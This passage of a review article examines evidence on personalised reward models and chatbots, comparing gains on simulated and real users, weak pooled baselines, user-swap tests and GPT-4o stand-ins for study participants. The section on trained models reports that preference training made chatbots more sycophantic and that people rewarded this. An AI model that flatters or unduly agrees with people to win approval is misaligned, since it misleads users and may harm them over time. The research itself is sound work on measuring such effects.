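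This is reassuring about the average text, but Brown and colleagues used broad categories such as white and non-white, which can hide differences between smaller groups. Averaging over texts can hide differences too. If a model agrees more with white annotators on posts written in African American English and more with non-white annotators on other posts, its overall agreement with the two groups could be equal. To find this, an audit would have to compare the model's agreement with each group on each kind of text.

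## The same methods tested on simulated and real users

Researchers usually test methods for learning individual tastes from preference pairs with users simulated by language models, as *PRISM-X* notes. A few studies have run the same methods on both simulated and real users. Their results can show whether the same methods perform best in both cases and whether the gain from personalisation is about the same size.

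### Large gaps on simulated users, small ones on TL;DR

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods, most of them built on the language model LLaMA 2 7B, on three datasets. Two of the datasets have simulated users. In Personalized Soups, the users are written instructions, and in PersonalLLM, the researchers treated eight reward models as the users. The third dataset contains the choices of the five most active annotators in Reddit TL;DR.

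They called a pair disputed if any user disagreed with the others, and highly disputed if at least 30% of users disagreed with the majority. They also calculated how often the majority vote matched each user's own label, which is roughly the best a pooled model could do for that user.

| Dataset | Users | Disputed pairs | Highly disputed pairs | Accuracy of the majority vote, by user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
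| Personalized Soups | 6 simulated | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 simulated | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 5 real | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |

Personalisation helped most on Personalized Soups, and the best methods also had a clear lead on PersonalLLM. On TL;DR, every method scored about the same as the pooled model except one, a retrieval method that shows a language model three of the user's earlier choices on similar prompts. That method did little better than guessing on any dataset.

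Dong and colleagues report in their abstract that methods can differ by as much as 36% when users strongly disagree. Only Personalized Soups fits that condition. Its pooled model can match just over half of each user's labels, so a perfect personalised model could gain more than 40 points. The 36% is a difference between methods, not necessarily between a personalised model and a pooled one, and it doesn't show how the methods compared on the real annotators.

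Dong and colleagues explain the TL;DR result by its low disagreement, but TL;DR has more highly disputed pairs than PersonalLLM does. With five annotators, a highly disputed pair is one that splits them 3–2, and the remaining disputed pairs split them 4–1. If all five labelled every pair, the average accuracy of the majority vote would be

0.51 × 100% + 0.22 × 80% + 0.27 × 60% = 84.8%

which falls inside the reported range. That leaves 15 points for personalisation to gain, if all the disagreement is stable. The same calculation for PersonalLLM gives between 15 and 26 points, so the two datasets may offer similar room on paper.

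A more likely explanation is that much of the TL;DR disagreement is noise. Suppose the five annotators had identical preferences. If each mislabelled about one pair in eight at random, 49% of pairs would be disputed and 12% highly disputed. If they were instead certain about 48% of pairs and chose randomly on the rest, 49% would again be disputed, but 33% highly disputed. The actual highly disputed share was 27%, which lies between the two, so annotators with no lasting differences could have produced it. This doesn't prove that the five had the same tastes. They were also the most active annotators in the dataset, so a shortage of labels probably doesn't explain the lack of gains.

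Results for some methods also differ between simulated datasets. GPO, which predicts a user's scores from examples without further training, failed to learn the preferences in Personalized Soups, and more data didn't help. But it was the best method tested for new PersonalLLM users. With 30 to 300 labels per user, it performed nearly as well as separate reward models trained on about 100,000.

The side effects of personalisation, like the gains, were larger with simulated users. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already performed well on safety and reasoning, trained it further on individual users, and tested it on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Accuracy on safety and reasoning fell by up to 20% after training on the simulated users, but hardly changed after training on the TL;DR annotators. The drop is a good reason to check for such damage, but it is uncertain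 how large the damage would be for real users, since few real people want the "unfriendly" answers that some of the simulated users in Personalized Soups ask for.

### Gains over a pooled model on four benchmarks

Xu and colleagues tested their own method, PerSPL, and five personalised methods from earlier papers on two benchmarks with simulated users and two with real users. PerSPL is designed to make up for scarce labels by using unlabelled answers. To do so, it has to predict from a single answer whether a particular user would like it.

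Ordinary Bradley–Terry scores don't allow this, because only the gap between two answers to the same prompt matters. In Xu and colleagues' example, the preferred and rejected answers to one prompt score 101 and 100, and those to another score 1 and 0. The model ranks both pairs correctly, yet the rejected answer to the first prompt scores far above the preferred answer to the second. PerSPL therefore adds a penalty during training,

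((r⁺ + r⁻) / 2)²

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. The penalty pulls the midpoint of each pair towards zero. Both pairs in the example could then score 0.5 and −0.5, and scores become comparable across prompts.

PerSPL next fits a curve for each user that converts an answer's score into the probability that the user would prefer that answer. It uses the curve to label a large shared pool of answers, leaves out those with uncertain labels, and retrains the reward model on the real and predicted labels together. It repeats this process several times.

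The table shows Xu and colleagues' results for seen users as personalisation gains, in percentage points over their pooled model. PersonalLLM and HelpSteer2 users have weights drawn with α = 0.1, and each TL;DR user supplies 100 labels. LoRe and MRM combine a few shared scorers using each user's own weights, VPL infers a user's tastes with an encoder, and PAL places users between prototypes. The table also includes Skywork V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model that Xu and colleagues used without further training.

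| Method | PersonalLLM (simulated) | HelpSteer2 (simulated) | TL;DR (real) | Chatbot Arena (real) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerSPL | +6.9 | +8.6 | +7.5 | +2.7 |
| LoRe | +5.8 | +6.6 | +2.1 | +1.0 |
| MRM | +2.8 | +7.7 | +6.8 | +0.4 |
| GPO | +0.3 | +2.8 | +0.6 | −0.8 |
| VPL | +0.8 | −3.4 | −6.2 | −15.3 |
| PAL | −4.1 | −5.9 | −6.3 | −21.9 |
| Skywork V2 (not personalised) | −7.2 | +4.0 | +1.3 | +0.1 |
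| *Accuracy of the pooled model* | *88.8%* | *63.0%* | *63.2%* | *80.3%* |

The gains of the three best methods are 60% to 85% smaller on Chatbot Arena than on PersonalLLM. Part of the reason may be that seen users supply 45 labels in PersonalLLM but only 25 in Arena. Gains on PersonalLLM also depend on the designer's choice of α. Setting α to 0.001 makes each simulated user follow a single reward model almost exclusively, and it raises PerSPL's gain from 6.9 to 11.4 points. That increase is larger than PerSPL's entire gain on Arena.

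The TL;DR column doesn't fit this pattern. PerSPL and MRM gain about 7 points there, as much as on simulated users, although Dong and colleagues found almost no benefit from personalisation on the same source of data. The two studies used different annotators and methods, which may explain the conflict, but the pooled model in Xu and colleagues' test is also worth examining.

### A weak baseline makes a large gain

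On TL;DR, the pooled model's accuracy varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, and averaged below Skywork V2's. This is odd, because the pooled model uses Skywork's internal features and is trained on TL;DR labels, which Skywork was not. Measured against Skywork instead of the pooled model, the gains on TL;DR fall to 6.2 points for PerSPL, 5.5 for MRM and 0.8 for LoRe.

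HelpSteer2 is an even clearer case. With α at 0.01, PerSPL's accuracy was 66.0%, which is 12.9 points higher than the pooled model's 53.1% but only 3.7 points higher than the 62.3% scored by Skywork, which used no information about the users.

Training settings seem to matter as much as the differences between methods. PerSPL uses the same kind of reward model as LoRe, so without the penalty and the unlabelled answers it should be nearly the same method. Xu and colleagues ran this stripped-down version on TL;DR, and it scored 69.5% for seen users, compared with 65.3% for LoRe and 70.7% for full PerSPL. So 4.2 of the 5.4 points between LoRe and PerSPL probably come from choices such as the learning rate and the number of shared scorers, and only 1.2 from the penalty and the unlabelled answers. If better settings can add 4 points to LoRe, they might also improve the pooled model.

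LoRe was also more accurate for unseen TL;DR users, who supplied 50 labels each, than for seen users, who supplied 100 (68.4% against 65.3%). Since more labels should make a user easier to predict, the lower score for seen users looks like a problem with training. A better-trained LoRe might have gained more than the 2.1 points in the table.

### Do the rankings carry over?

The order of the methods is more stable than the size of their gains. PerSPL comes first on all four benchmarks, LoRe and MRM take the next two places, and PAL comes last. The order is identical on HelpSteer2 and TL;DR. Tests on simulated users alone would have correctly identified the three best methods for real users.

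The simulated benchmarks are less helpful for choosing between LoRe and MRM. LoRe is 3.0 points ahead on PersonalLLM, and MRM is 1.1 points ahead on HelpSteer2. The real datasets are also split, with MRM 4.7 points ahead on TL;DR and LoRe 0.6 points ahead on Arena. Given the stripped-down PerSPL's score, LoRe's deficit on TL;DR may be due more to LoRe's settings than to the dataset's users.

The Arena differences are also too small to support a firm ranking. Xu and colleagues had 571 test comparisons from 38 people, about half of them from seen users in any one run, so a one-point gain for seen users is about three comparisons. Xu and colleagues report a 95% interval of 0.1 to 3.5 points for PerSPL's lead over LoRe among these users. This interval measures variation between five runs, but every run used the same 38 people and test comparisons, so it doesn't measure how much the result would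 vary with different people. For unseen Arena users, MRM scored about one point below the pooled model.

Xu and colleagues ran VPL and PAL as released, on the small and old language models GPT-2 and OPT-350M, while the pooled model and the other methods used features from an 8-billion-parameter reward model. VPL beats the pooled model slightly on PersonalLLM and trails it by 15 points on Arena, but small models may be worse at judging open-ended conversations. The table therefore doesn't establish that VPL and PAL work on simulated users and fail on real ones. To isolate the effect of personalisation, VPL would have to be compared with a pooled GPT-2 trained on the same labels, as in Poddar and colleagues' original tests.

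### Real users, with base models of equal size

Ryan and colleagues removed this difference in size by running GPO, VPL, PAL and a pooled reward model on Llama models of the same sizes. Their benchmark, PersonalRewardBench, consists of the preference pairs from Chatbot Arena and PRISM that passed their filters for personal taste.

They also tested their own method, SynthesizeMe, which describes each user in words. A language model first generates possible reasons why the user preferred one answer to another. It keeps the reasons that help it predict the user's other choices and turns them into a short persona. It then selects a few of the user's past choices as examples. The persona and examples go into the prompt of a language-model judge or a reward model.

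Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, later used the same benchmark for a reward model that writes out its reasoning. P-GenRM reads some of the user's past choices, writes a persona and a set of weighted criteria suited to the current prompt, and scores both answers against them. These are the accuracies from the two papers with Llama 3.1 8B:

| Model | Arena, Ryan and colleagues | PRISM, Ryan and colleagues | Arena, Zhang and colleagues | PRISM, Zhang and colleagues |
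|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 68.3% | 64.3% | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| Pooled model plus SynthesizeMe | 69.7% | 62.7% | 69.8% | 62.8% |
| GPO | 56.7% | 56.5% | 57.9% | 57.3% |
| VPL | 54.9% | 58.2% | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| PAL | 56.7% | 54.2% | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| P-GenRM | – | – | 72.7% | 65.3% |

The pooled model beats GPO, VPL and PAL by 5 to 13 points, even though the benchmark's filters favour personalisation. The amount of training data could explain the gap, although a small base model can't this time. Ryan and colleagues trained the pooled model on the unfiltered datasets, which for Arena meant about 23,000 training entries. The filtered version of Arena has only 23 training users, who probably supplied fewer than 250 pairs in total.

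This comparison is fair for someone choosing a system, because a pooled model can use labels from people who gave only one or two. But it is a poor measure of the gain from personalisation, since that requires training both kinds of model on the same data. The personalised methods may have done worse because they had less data about good answers in general, rather than because information about the user didn't help.

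Comparing the pooled model with and without SynthesizeMe is much closer to a controlled test. With the 8B model, adding SynthesizeMe raised accuracy by 1.4 points on Arena and lowered it by 1.6 on PRISM. With a 70B model, accuracy rose by 0.7 points on Arena and fell by 0.1 on PRISM. The 95% intervals are about 5 points either way on Arena and 2 on PRISM, so these results are compatible with no gain or a gain of a few points.

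SynthesizeMe helped more when a language model judged the answers without fine-tuning. The 70B judge's accuracy rose from 56.7% to 62.0% on Arena and from 54.4% to 57.0% on PRISM. Most of the benefit came from the examples of past choices, since personas alone lowered the score on both datasets. On Arena, the personalised judge was still about 10 points less accurate than the pooled reward model. The examples may have partly taught the judge what Arena users in general prefer, which the reward model had already learned from thousands of votes.

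P-GenRM is the only method in the table that clearly beats the pooled model on real users. Its gains were 5.5 points on Arena and 2.1 on PRISM with 8B models, and 2.3 and 2.8 points with 70B models. The 8B gains rose to 8.7 and 4.8 points when P-GenRM produced 16 sets of criteria for each user and averaged the resulting scores with scores based on eight similar users' criteria.

P-GenRM and the pooled model differ in more than their knowledge of the user. Zhang and colleagues trained P-GenRM first on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3, a much stronger model, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct predictions, and finally on harder examples. The pooled model gives a score without reasoning and has only one attempt. Testing a pooled model that reasons in the same way but doesn't see the user's history would show how much of the gain comes from the reasoning.

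### Improvement without any information about users

Some pluralistic methods don't try to identify the user at all. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, changed one number in DPO, the method that trains a chatbot directly on preference pairs. Ordinary DPO uses a fixed β to convert a gap between two answers into a probability of preference. MixDPO treats β as varying from one label to the next and learns its distribution:

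loss = −log(average over β of σ(βΔ))

where Δ is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score, before multiplication by β. A large β means that people react strongly to a difference in score, and a β near zero means that their choice is close to a coin toss.

As a result, labels that contradict the chatbot change it less during training. Suppose the chatbot scores the rejected answer 50 points higher than the preferred one. With β fixed at 0.1, the loss is 5.0. If β is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.19, which has the same average, the loss is 1.7, because the label might come from someone who barely cared which answer they chose.

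Imai and colleagues tested this on three datasets with labels from real people. They expected varied preferences in PRISM and Community Alignment, and used HH-RLHF as a relatively uniform control. Each score is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 Turbo preferred the chatbot's answer after preference training to its answer before. Log-normal and gamma are two families of distributions for β.

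| Dataset and base model | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia 2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama 3.2 1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia 2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama 3.2 1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| HH-RLHF, Pythia 2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama 3.2 1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

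Imai and colleagues conclude that the method helps most where preferences vary most. The Pythia results support this, with gains of up to 12 points on the two datasets with varied preferences, PRISM and Community Alignment. The Llama results mostly don't, because the log-normal version gained almost as much on the supposedly uniform HH-RLHF (2.2 points) as on PRISM (2.6 points), and almost nothing on Community Alignment.

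The gamma version's results on HH-RLHF are harder to reconcile with the theory. If people's preferences in this dataset are equally strong, the learned distribution should narrow around one value and MixDPO should behave like DPO. Imai and colleagues find that the variance of β falls quickly, but the chatbot's score drops by 11 points with Pythia and 17 with Llama. HH-RLHF is also a questionable example of uniform preferences, because its two halves come from annotators who followed conflicting instructions.

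A population with identical tastes would still produce a wide distribution of β if some pairs were easy to judge and others close. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that MixDPO assumes people rank the answers the same way and differ only in how sharply they react. The gains on PRISM may therefore come from handling noisy labels better, which would improve a pooled chatbot but wouldn't help it serve people who disagree.

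### Swapping users

A method can beat its baseline because it knows the user, or because it has better training, more data or more computing power. One way to separate these explanations is to give each user the fitted parameters or past choices of someone else and test the model again. The personalisation gain then splits into two parts:

own − pooled = (own − swapped) + (swapped − pooled)

"Own" is the method's accuracy when it is given the right user's information, and "swapped" is its accuracy when it is given another user's. The first part depends on knowing the user, and the second includes everything else that makes the method better or worse than the pooled model.

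In the population where 60% of people always choose A and 40% always choose B, the pooled model is right 60% of the time and a perfect personalised model is always right, a gain of 40 points. If the personalised model is given information from a randomly chosen person instead of the user, its accuracy drops 48 points to 52%, which is 8 points below the pooled model. The 40-point gain is therefore the 48-point drop minus the 8-point shortfall. When users really disagree and the model has learned their tastes, swapping their information should greatly reduce accuracy.

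In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) ran such a test and found almost no damage. The task was to explain why a product or place on Amazon, Yelp or Google would suit a particular user. A language model read a summary of the user's tastes and wrote 64 candidate explanations, and each method had to pick the best. The picks were scored with ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording a text shares, in the same order, with a reference, in this case an explanation based on the user's own review.

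The methods included VPL, PAL, LoRe and GPO. For each user, Ma and colleagues took up to eight earlier interactions, paired the candidates, and labelled the one in each pair that was closer to the user's own text as preferred. When they swapped the fitted parameters or labelled examples between users, the score changed by at most 0.0008 for every trained method.

That is tiny compared with the differences between methods. On Amazon, GPO scored 0.269 and a general-purpose language-model judge 0.203, so the user's identity accounts for roughly 1% of GPO's lead. GPO had learned something useful about selecting explanations, but almost none of it was specific to the user. Without the swap, readers could easily have mistaken its lead for evidence of personalisation.

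This result may not carry over to chatbot preferences. Ma and colleagues point out that every candidate already reflected the user's profile, so there may have been little personal variation left to select for. They also scored the choices by word overlap rather than asking users which explanation was better. A swap could matter far more in a dataset where users choose between a long answer and a short one and have firm views about length.

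Xu and colleagues do not include a swap in any of their comparisons, so the source of PerSPL's 7.5-point gain on TL;DR remains unclear. They also compared PerSPL with MRM on HelpSteer2 with randomly reversed labels, and the result suggests that at least some of PerSPL's advantage can arise without knowledge of the user.

In a related check, Ryan and colleagues tested whether SynthesizeMe's personas fit their users. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a chatbot, and GPT-4o mini judged whether each persona matched the statement. Personas written by the 70B model matched their own user's statement 56% of the time and a random user's about 47% of the time. The personas contain some information about the individual, but much of the apparent fit comes from descriptions that would suit almost anyone, such as valuing clear and accurate answers.

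The strongest evidence that a model has learned the tastes of real individuals comes from one of Zhang and colleagues' tests of P-GenRM. They scored answers with eight sets of criteria based on the user's own history, and separately with criteria based on the histories of eight similar users. This isn't a full swap, because similar users should do less damage than random ones. The results with the 8B model split as follows:

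| | Own history | Similar users' histories | Pooled model | Gain from own history | Part that depends on the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 73.6% | 66.9% | 67.2% | 6.4 points | 6.7 points |
| PRISM | 65.8% | 57.7% | 63.3% | 2.5 points | 8.1 points |

Replacing the user's history removes the whole gain on both datasets. On PRISM, it also leaves P-GenRM well below the pooled model, as expected if PRISM's users differ and the model relies on what it has learned about them.

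The user's own history may also help for reasons that have little to do with taste. PRISM participants often gave several ratings on one topic, and a history can include earlier turns of the same conversation, which show what the person is trying to find out. Earlier turns are less of a concern on Arena, where only 15% of the filtered conversations have more than one turn, but people there also return to favourite subjects. A stricter test would take the examples from other topics and swap them between users who had asked similar questions.

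## Personalised models judged by the people they were trained on

Most tests of personalisation check whether a model can predict which of two recorded answers a person preferred. They can't check whether the person would like a new answer the model writes for them, because the people who supplied the data are rarely available to judge it. In September 2025, nearly two years after the original PRISM study, *PRISM-X* recruited 530 of its 1,500 participants again to compare four chatbots, including one trained on their own earlier ratings.

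### Four chatbots, compared blind

The base model was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B chatbot without further training. The pooled model was the same chatbot after standard DPO training on everyone's PRISM ratings. The personalised model used Li and colleagues' version of DPO, which puts a learned user embedding before each prompt. Each embedding is a weighted sum of components that all users share, so a person who gave few ratings can benefit from other people's.

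The prompted model had no extra training, but it received a written description of the participant. For some participants the description contained only demographics, and for others it also included GPT-4o's summary of their stated preferences and earlier conversations. The researchers also varied the size of this model between 8 and 70 billion parameters.

Participants completed four rounds, one each on a subject of their choice, something important to them, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing. The wellbeing topic was new, and the other three came from PRISM. In each round, participants wrote an opening prompt, saw four anonymous answers in random positions, and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four chatbots for at least two minutes before ranking them, rating them from 0 to 100, and stating the most they would pay for a week's subscription.

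| Model | Favourite after one answer | Odds of ranking first after the conversation, relative to base | Rating, relative to base | Weekly price, relative to base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | 1.7 | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 1.6 | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | 0.8 | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

The personalised model led on all four measures, but most of its advantage over the base model came from training on everyone's pooled preferences. Pooled training alone raised ratings by 4.33 points, and personalisation added 1.46. When a participant's favourite first answer came from either the pooled or the personalised model, it came from the personalised model 53% of the time. After the full conversations, the difference in how often the two ranked first was small enough to be chance.

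Even the 1.46 points may be too high. The chatbots sometimes showed an error message instead of an answer, most often with the pooled model. The researchers adjusted for these errors statistically, but when they instead deleted the affected data, in three different ways, the personalised model's advantage fell to between 0.4 and 0.9 points. Judging by the reported intervals, none of these smaller advantages would be clearly different from zero. The lead in first choices is more robust. Depending on how the researchers handled the errors, the odds of choosing the personalised model were 11% to 24% higher than those of choosing the pooled one.

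The prompted model did worse than the base model, which had no information about the user. The researchers call the differences between the prompted model's versions minimal, but the average rating was 52 with demographics alone and 59 with the added summary. The base model's average also works out at about 59, so the deficit seems to come from the demographics-only version. The researchers caution that they used small open models and did not optimise the prompts, and that prompting probably works better with the strongest models.

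Participants also picked the answer that felt most personalised to them, and their choices ranked the four models in the same order. They found the pooled model, which had no information about them, more personal than the model that had been given their description. Users' impressions are evidently a poor measure of whether a chatbot is personalised.

### How a pooled model can adapt to the person

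The researchers had expected that training on people with contradictory preferences might produce a chatbot that suited nobody well. They attribute the pooled model's success partly to people revealing their preferences in their prompts. Suppose participants who ask about prayer mostly like answers that draw on faith, and those who ask about meditation apps mostly like secular ones. A pooled model can learn both patterns without knowing who is asking. If the returning participants raised the same subjects in the same style as before, the pooled model may already have been partly personalised to them.

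This is a milder version of the earlier example in which one group labelled only cooking prompts and the other only coding prompts. If a pooled model can correctly predict which of two equal groups a labeller belongs to from the prompt 80% of the time, its best accuracy on disputed pairs rises from 50% to 80%, and the largest possible gain from personalisation falls by 60%. The groups still disagree as much as before.

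Many simulated benchmarks exclude this effect by design. In UF-P-2, both users judge the same prompts, and *PERSONA* assigns questions to its personas at random. Both choices make it easier to see whether a method has learned about the user. But in ordinary use people write their own prompts, so these benchmarks probably overstate how much a personalised chatbot would improve on a pooled one.

The evidence for this explanation in PRISM-X is indirect. The trained models' advantage was about as large for emotional wellbeing, a topic absent from the training data, so it did not depend on familiar subjects, though people may still have written in a familiar style. A shortage of labels could also explain why the advantage was small, since the median PRISM participant supplied only 19 comparisons. Changing tastes are a less likely cause, because 92% of participants agreed that the preferences they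 wrote in 2023 still represented them.

It would have been useful to include a fifth chatbot, the personalised model running on another participant's embedding. Like the swap tests described earlier, it would have shown how much of the personalised model's advantage over the pooled model depends on using the participant's own embedding.

### Longer, more specific and more flattering

Some of what the trained models learned was to write more. Their first answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the base model and 262 for the prompted one. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of being the favourite by 1.57, so 49 more characters would multiply them by

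1.57^0.49 ≈ 1.25

The actual odds relative to the base model were 1.31 for the pooled model and 1.46 for the personalised one. If both wrote answers of average length and the effect of length is causal, length explains roughly four fifths of the pooled model's lead on a log scale and three fifths of the personalised model's. The researchers' adjustment for length also reduced the pooled model's lead more than the personalised model's, and left the personalised model significantly ahead of the base model in first choices, rankings and ratings.

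The researchers also had GPT-5.4 score the chatbots' behaviour from 1 to 10. Training raised scores for specificity by 0.46 points, for sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement) by 0.50, and for acting like a friend by 0.63. People gave higher ratings to conversations with more of each trait, even after adjusting for length. Multiplying each increase by its association with ratings gives a rough idea of its importance:

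| Trait | Increase from training | Rating points per unit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Sycophancy | 0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Acting like a friend | 0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

The two trained models scored about 7 points higher than the other two, so sycophancy might account for about one of those points. These are associations, and people who already liked a chatbot may have prompted it to give more specific answers. But the pattern helps explain why pooled training worked so well. Most people seem to like detailed and agreeable answers, at least for a few minutes, and a chatbot can give such answers without knowing who the person is. The researchers warn that the same traits may harm people over months of use, which their experiment could not measure.

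### GPT-4o in place of each participant

The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. It received the person's demographics, their description of how an AI should behave, and their account of their values. In one condition, GPT-4o read and ranked the four conversations the real person had held. In the other, it got the same instructions as the person, held its own conversations with the four chatbots, and ranked those.

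The models' estimated overall popularity among simulated participants correlated with their estimated popularity among real participants at 0.99 when GPT-4o read the human conversations and at 0.98 when it held its own conversations. With only four models, though, a correlation this high mostly reflects the large gap between the two trained models and the other two. When GPT-4o read the human conversations, the pooled model ranked above the personalised one, reversing the human order.

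GPT-4o was much less accurate about individuals. It picked the person's favourite in 40.1% of trials when it read their conversations and in 32.3% when it held its own. Guessing at random would give 25%. A better comparison is to name the personalised model every time. The odds of ranking first imply that people put it first in

1.7 / (1.7 + 1.6 + 1 + 0.8) = 33%

of trials. GPT-4o's own conversations therefore told the researchers no more about a person's favourite than the models' overall popularity would have. Reading the real conversations helped, but only by about 7 points.

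The researchers compare these figures with people's own consistency. The chatbot a person rated highest was also the one they ranked first in 68.8% of trials. People gave the rating and the ranking in the same sitting, about the same conversations, so this isn't a repeat test like those discussed earlier. They might agree with themselves less often after a week. Still, the gap between 40% and 69% is too large for human inconsistency alone to explain.

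Part of the problem was that GPT-4o's rankings depended on the order in which it saw the chatbots. People ranked the chatbot in the first position best 24.1% of the time and the one in the last position best 28.6% of the time, both close to the 25% expected if position had no effect. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, the figures were 44.9% and 7.2%. The researchers had randomised the order, so this bias favoured no model overall. That is how the simulation could rank the models well while doing badly on individual trials. In a study that always showed the models in the same order, the bias could easily have decided which model ranked first.

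| | People | GPT-4o reading people's conversations | GPT-4o holding its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained models beat the base model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prompted model comes last | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Personalised model beats the pooled one | Slightly | No | Yes |
| Matches the person's favourite | 68.8% | 40.1% | 32.3% |
| First position ranked best | 24.1% | 33.8% | 44.9% |

Researchers using only simulated users would have correctly concluded that preference training helps and that these prompts don't. They would also have found that longer, more specific and more sycophantic answers tend to win. Whether they got the value of personalisation right would have depended on the kind of simulation they chose. They could not have predicted which chatbot a particular person would like.

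Simulating the participants would also have given a misleading picture of the conversations. Simulated participants favoured standing policy debates, such as universal basic income and remote work. Only real people brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, or recent news. The simulated participants were also much more alike than real people were, and they flattered the chatbots, scoring 3.4 out of 10 for sycophancy compared with 1.2 for people. In conversations with real people, more sycophancy from either side predicted more from the other in the next turn. When a simulated participant became more sycophantic, the chatbot became less so. A simulated study could therefore miss the escalating mutual flattery that occurs with real users.

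GPT-4o is now an old model, and the researchers describe their simulation as common but fairly naive. More capable simulators may do better on all of this, but showing this would require the same kind of human comparison.

### Training on simulated users and testing on real ones

PRISM-X used simulated users only for evaluation, but they can also supply the training data. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *FSPO*, give the most encouraging evidence so far that a chatbot trained on simulated users can suit real ones. In their method, few-shot preference optimisation, a chatbot reads up to eight of a user's labelled pairs before answering a new question. They trained it on many simulated users with IPO, a close relative of DPO, so that it learned to infer a person's tastes from such examples.

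The main test has 1,500 personas, built from combinations of age, gender and location. To make the answers more varied, Singh and colleagues had language models list different views on a question and write one answer for each. They also made the personas more consistent. If a description did not settle which answer the persona would prefer, GPT-4o picked one at random and added a detail to the description to justify the choice. This cut the average entropy of the labels from 0.64 to 0.13 nats. For a single pair, that is like changing the odds of the two labels from 66/34 to 97/3, which would raise the chance of getting the same label twice from 55% to 94%. These personas are much easier to learn from than the people in PRISM.

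For the human test, Singh and colleagues recruited 50 people, who labelled some pairs and then compared the chatbot's personalised answers with those of a baseline on 11 new questions. The two baselines were the starting chatbot, Llama 3.2 3B, and the same chatbot after supervised fine-tuning, which trained it to imitate the varied answers in the dataset. In the simulated test, GPT-4o judged each answer on behalf of a persona.

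| Comparison | Simulated users | Real users |
|---|---|---|
| FSPO against the starting chatbot | 82.6% | 68.2% |
| FSPO against supervised fine-tuning | – | 72.3% |
| FSPO with a written guess about the user, against the starting chatbot | 90.3% | – |
| Ordinary IPO, with no examples from the user, against the starting chatbot | 72.4% | – |
| VPL against the starting chatbot | 67.3% | – |
| Starting chatbot shown the user's examples, against itself without them | 63.2% | – |

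Real people preferred FSPO's answers about two thirds of the time, so training on simulated users clearly helped. But its margin above 50% fell from 32.6 percentage points with simulated users to 18.2 with real ones, a 44% drop. The paper mistakenly describes the 1,500 users as real at one point, but the only real users are the 50 in the human test.

Singh and colleagues did not include ordinary IPO in the human test, so we don't know how much of the human result comes from personalisation. In simulated comparisons, ordinary IPO won 72.4% of the time without seeing the user's examples, which is over two thirds of FSPO's lead. If the same proportion held for real people, a pooled chatbot trained this way would beat the starting model about 62% of the time, and personalisation would add only 6 points. That is a guess, but it would be consistent with PRISM-X, where pooled training produced three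 quarters of the improvement in ratings.

FSPO's advantage over ordinary IPO also depends on the number of examples from each simulated user. With four, FSPO won 72.1% of comparisons, no better than IPO with none. It outperformed IPO only when it had eight. Users of a real service would need to provide those eight labels before seeing any benefit, unless the service could infer their preferences another way.

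Singh and colleagues asked for advice on topics where tastes differ harmlessly, such as hobbies and travel, and deliberately avoided questions about values. The advice people want on hobbies or travel depends heavily on their circumstances. A parent of small children and a student will want different weekend plans, and a few choices between a museum and a bar crawl will be enough to tell them apart. The result is good evidence that synthetic training data can work for recommendations, but it provides little evidence about moral or political disagreement.

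### When personalised answers are no better

A chatbot can also have accurate information about a user and use it badly. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) examines this with users of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The paper divides personalisation into three steps: inferring facts about a user from past conversations, deciding which facts matter for a new prompt, and using them in the answer.

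The share of inferred facts that human annotators judged doubtful or wrong was 22 percentage points higher for real conversations than for synthetic ones. The most common fault was overgeneralising, such as concluding from one translation request that a user was learning French. Annotators then marked about 20% of the facts as relevant to a given prompt, while language models marked 40–60%. The models agreed with one another more than people did, so asking several models would not have exposed the error.

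In the last step, Zhang and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answer prompts twice, once with only the facts that most annotators considered relevant and once without those facts. Annotators rated each pair of answers from 1 (strongly prefer the generic answer) to 5 (strongly prefer the personalised one). They rated the personalised answer no better than the generic one in 54.6% of cases.

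That figure includes ties and covers all five models. The average rating was 3.18, slightly in favour of personalisation. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored a little above the neutral 3, while the Qwen and Gemma models made their answers worse by personalising them. A deployed chatbot would probably do worse than the models tested, because it would have to choose the relevant facts itself instead of receiving them from human annotators.

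Despite the paper's title, the judges were three hired annotators, not the people for whom the models had personalised the answers. The annotators read a profile of a stranger and said which answer they preferred given each fact about that person. They could recognise a clumsy opening such as "Given your interest in machine learning", but they couldn't know whether the user would have found the advice useful. The test may therefore miss some of the benefit of personalisation. Zhang and colleagues agree that the user should ideally be the judge, as in PRISM-X.

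Language models acting as judges gave higher ratings, with averages from 3.41 to 4.02. Some open models gave higher scores to answers that explicitly mentioned a fact about the user, but such mentions made almost no difference to the human annotators' scores. Models that mentioned such facts more often in their own answers also rewarded them more as judges, although this is only suggestive because there were just five models.

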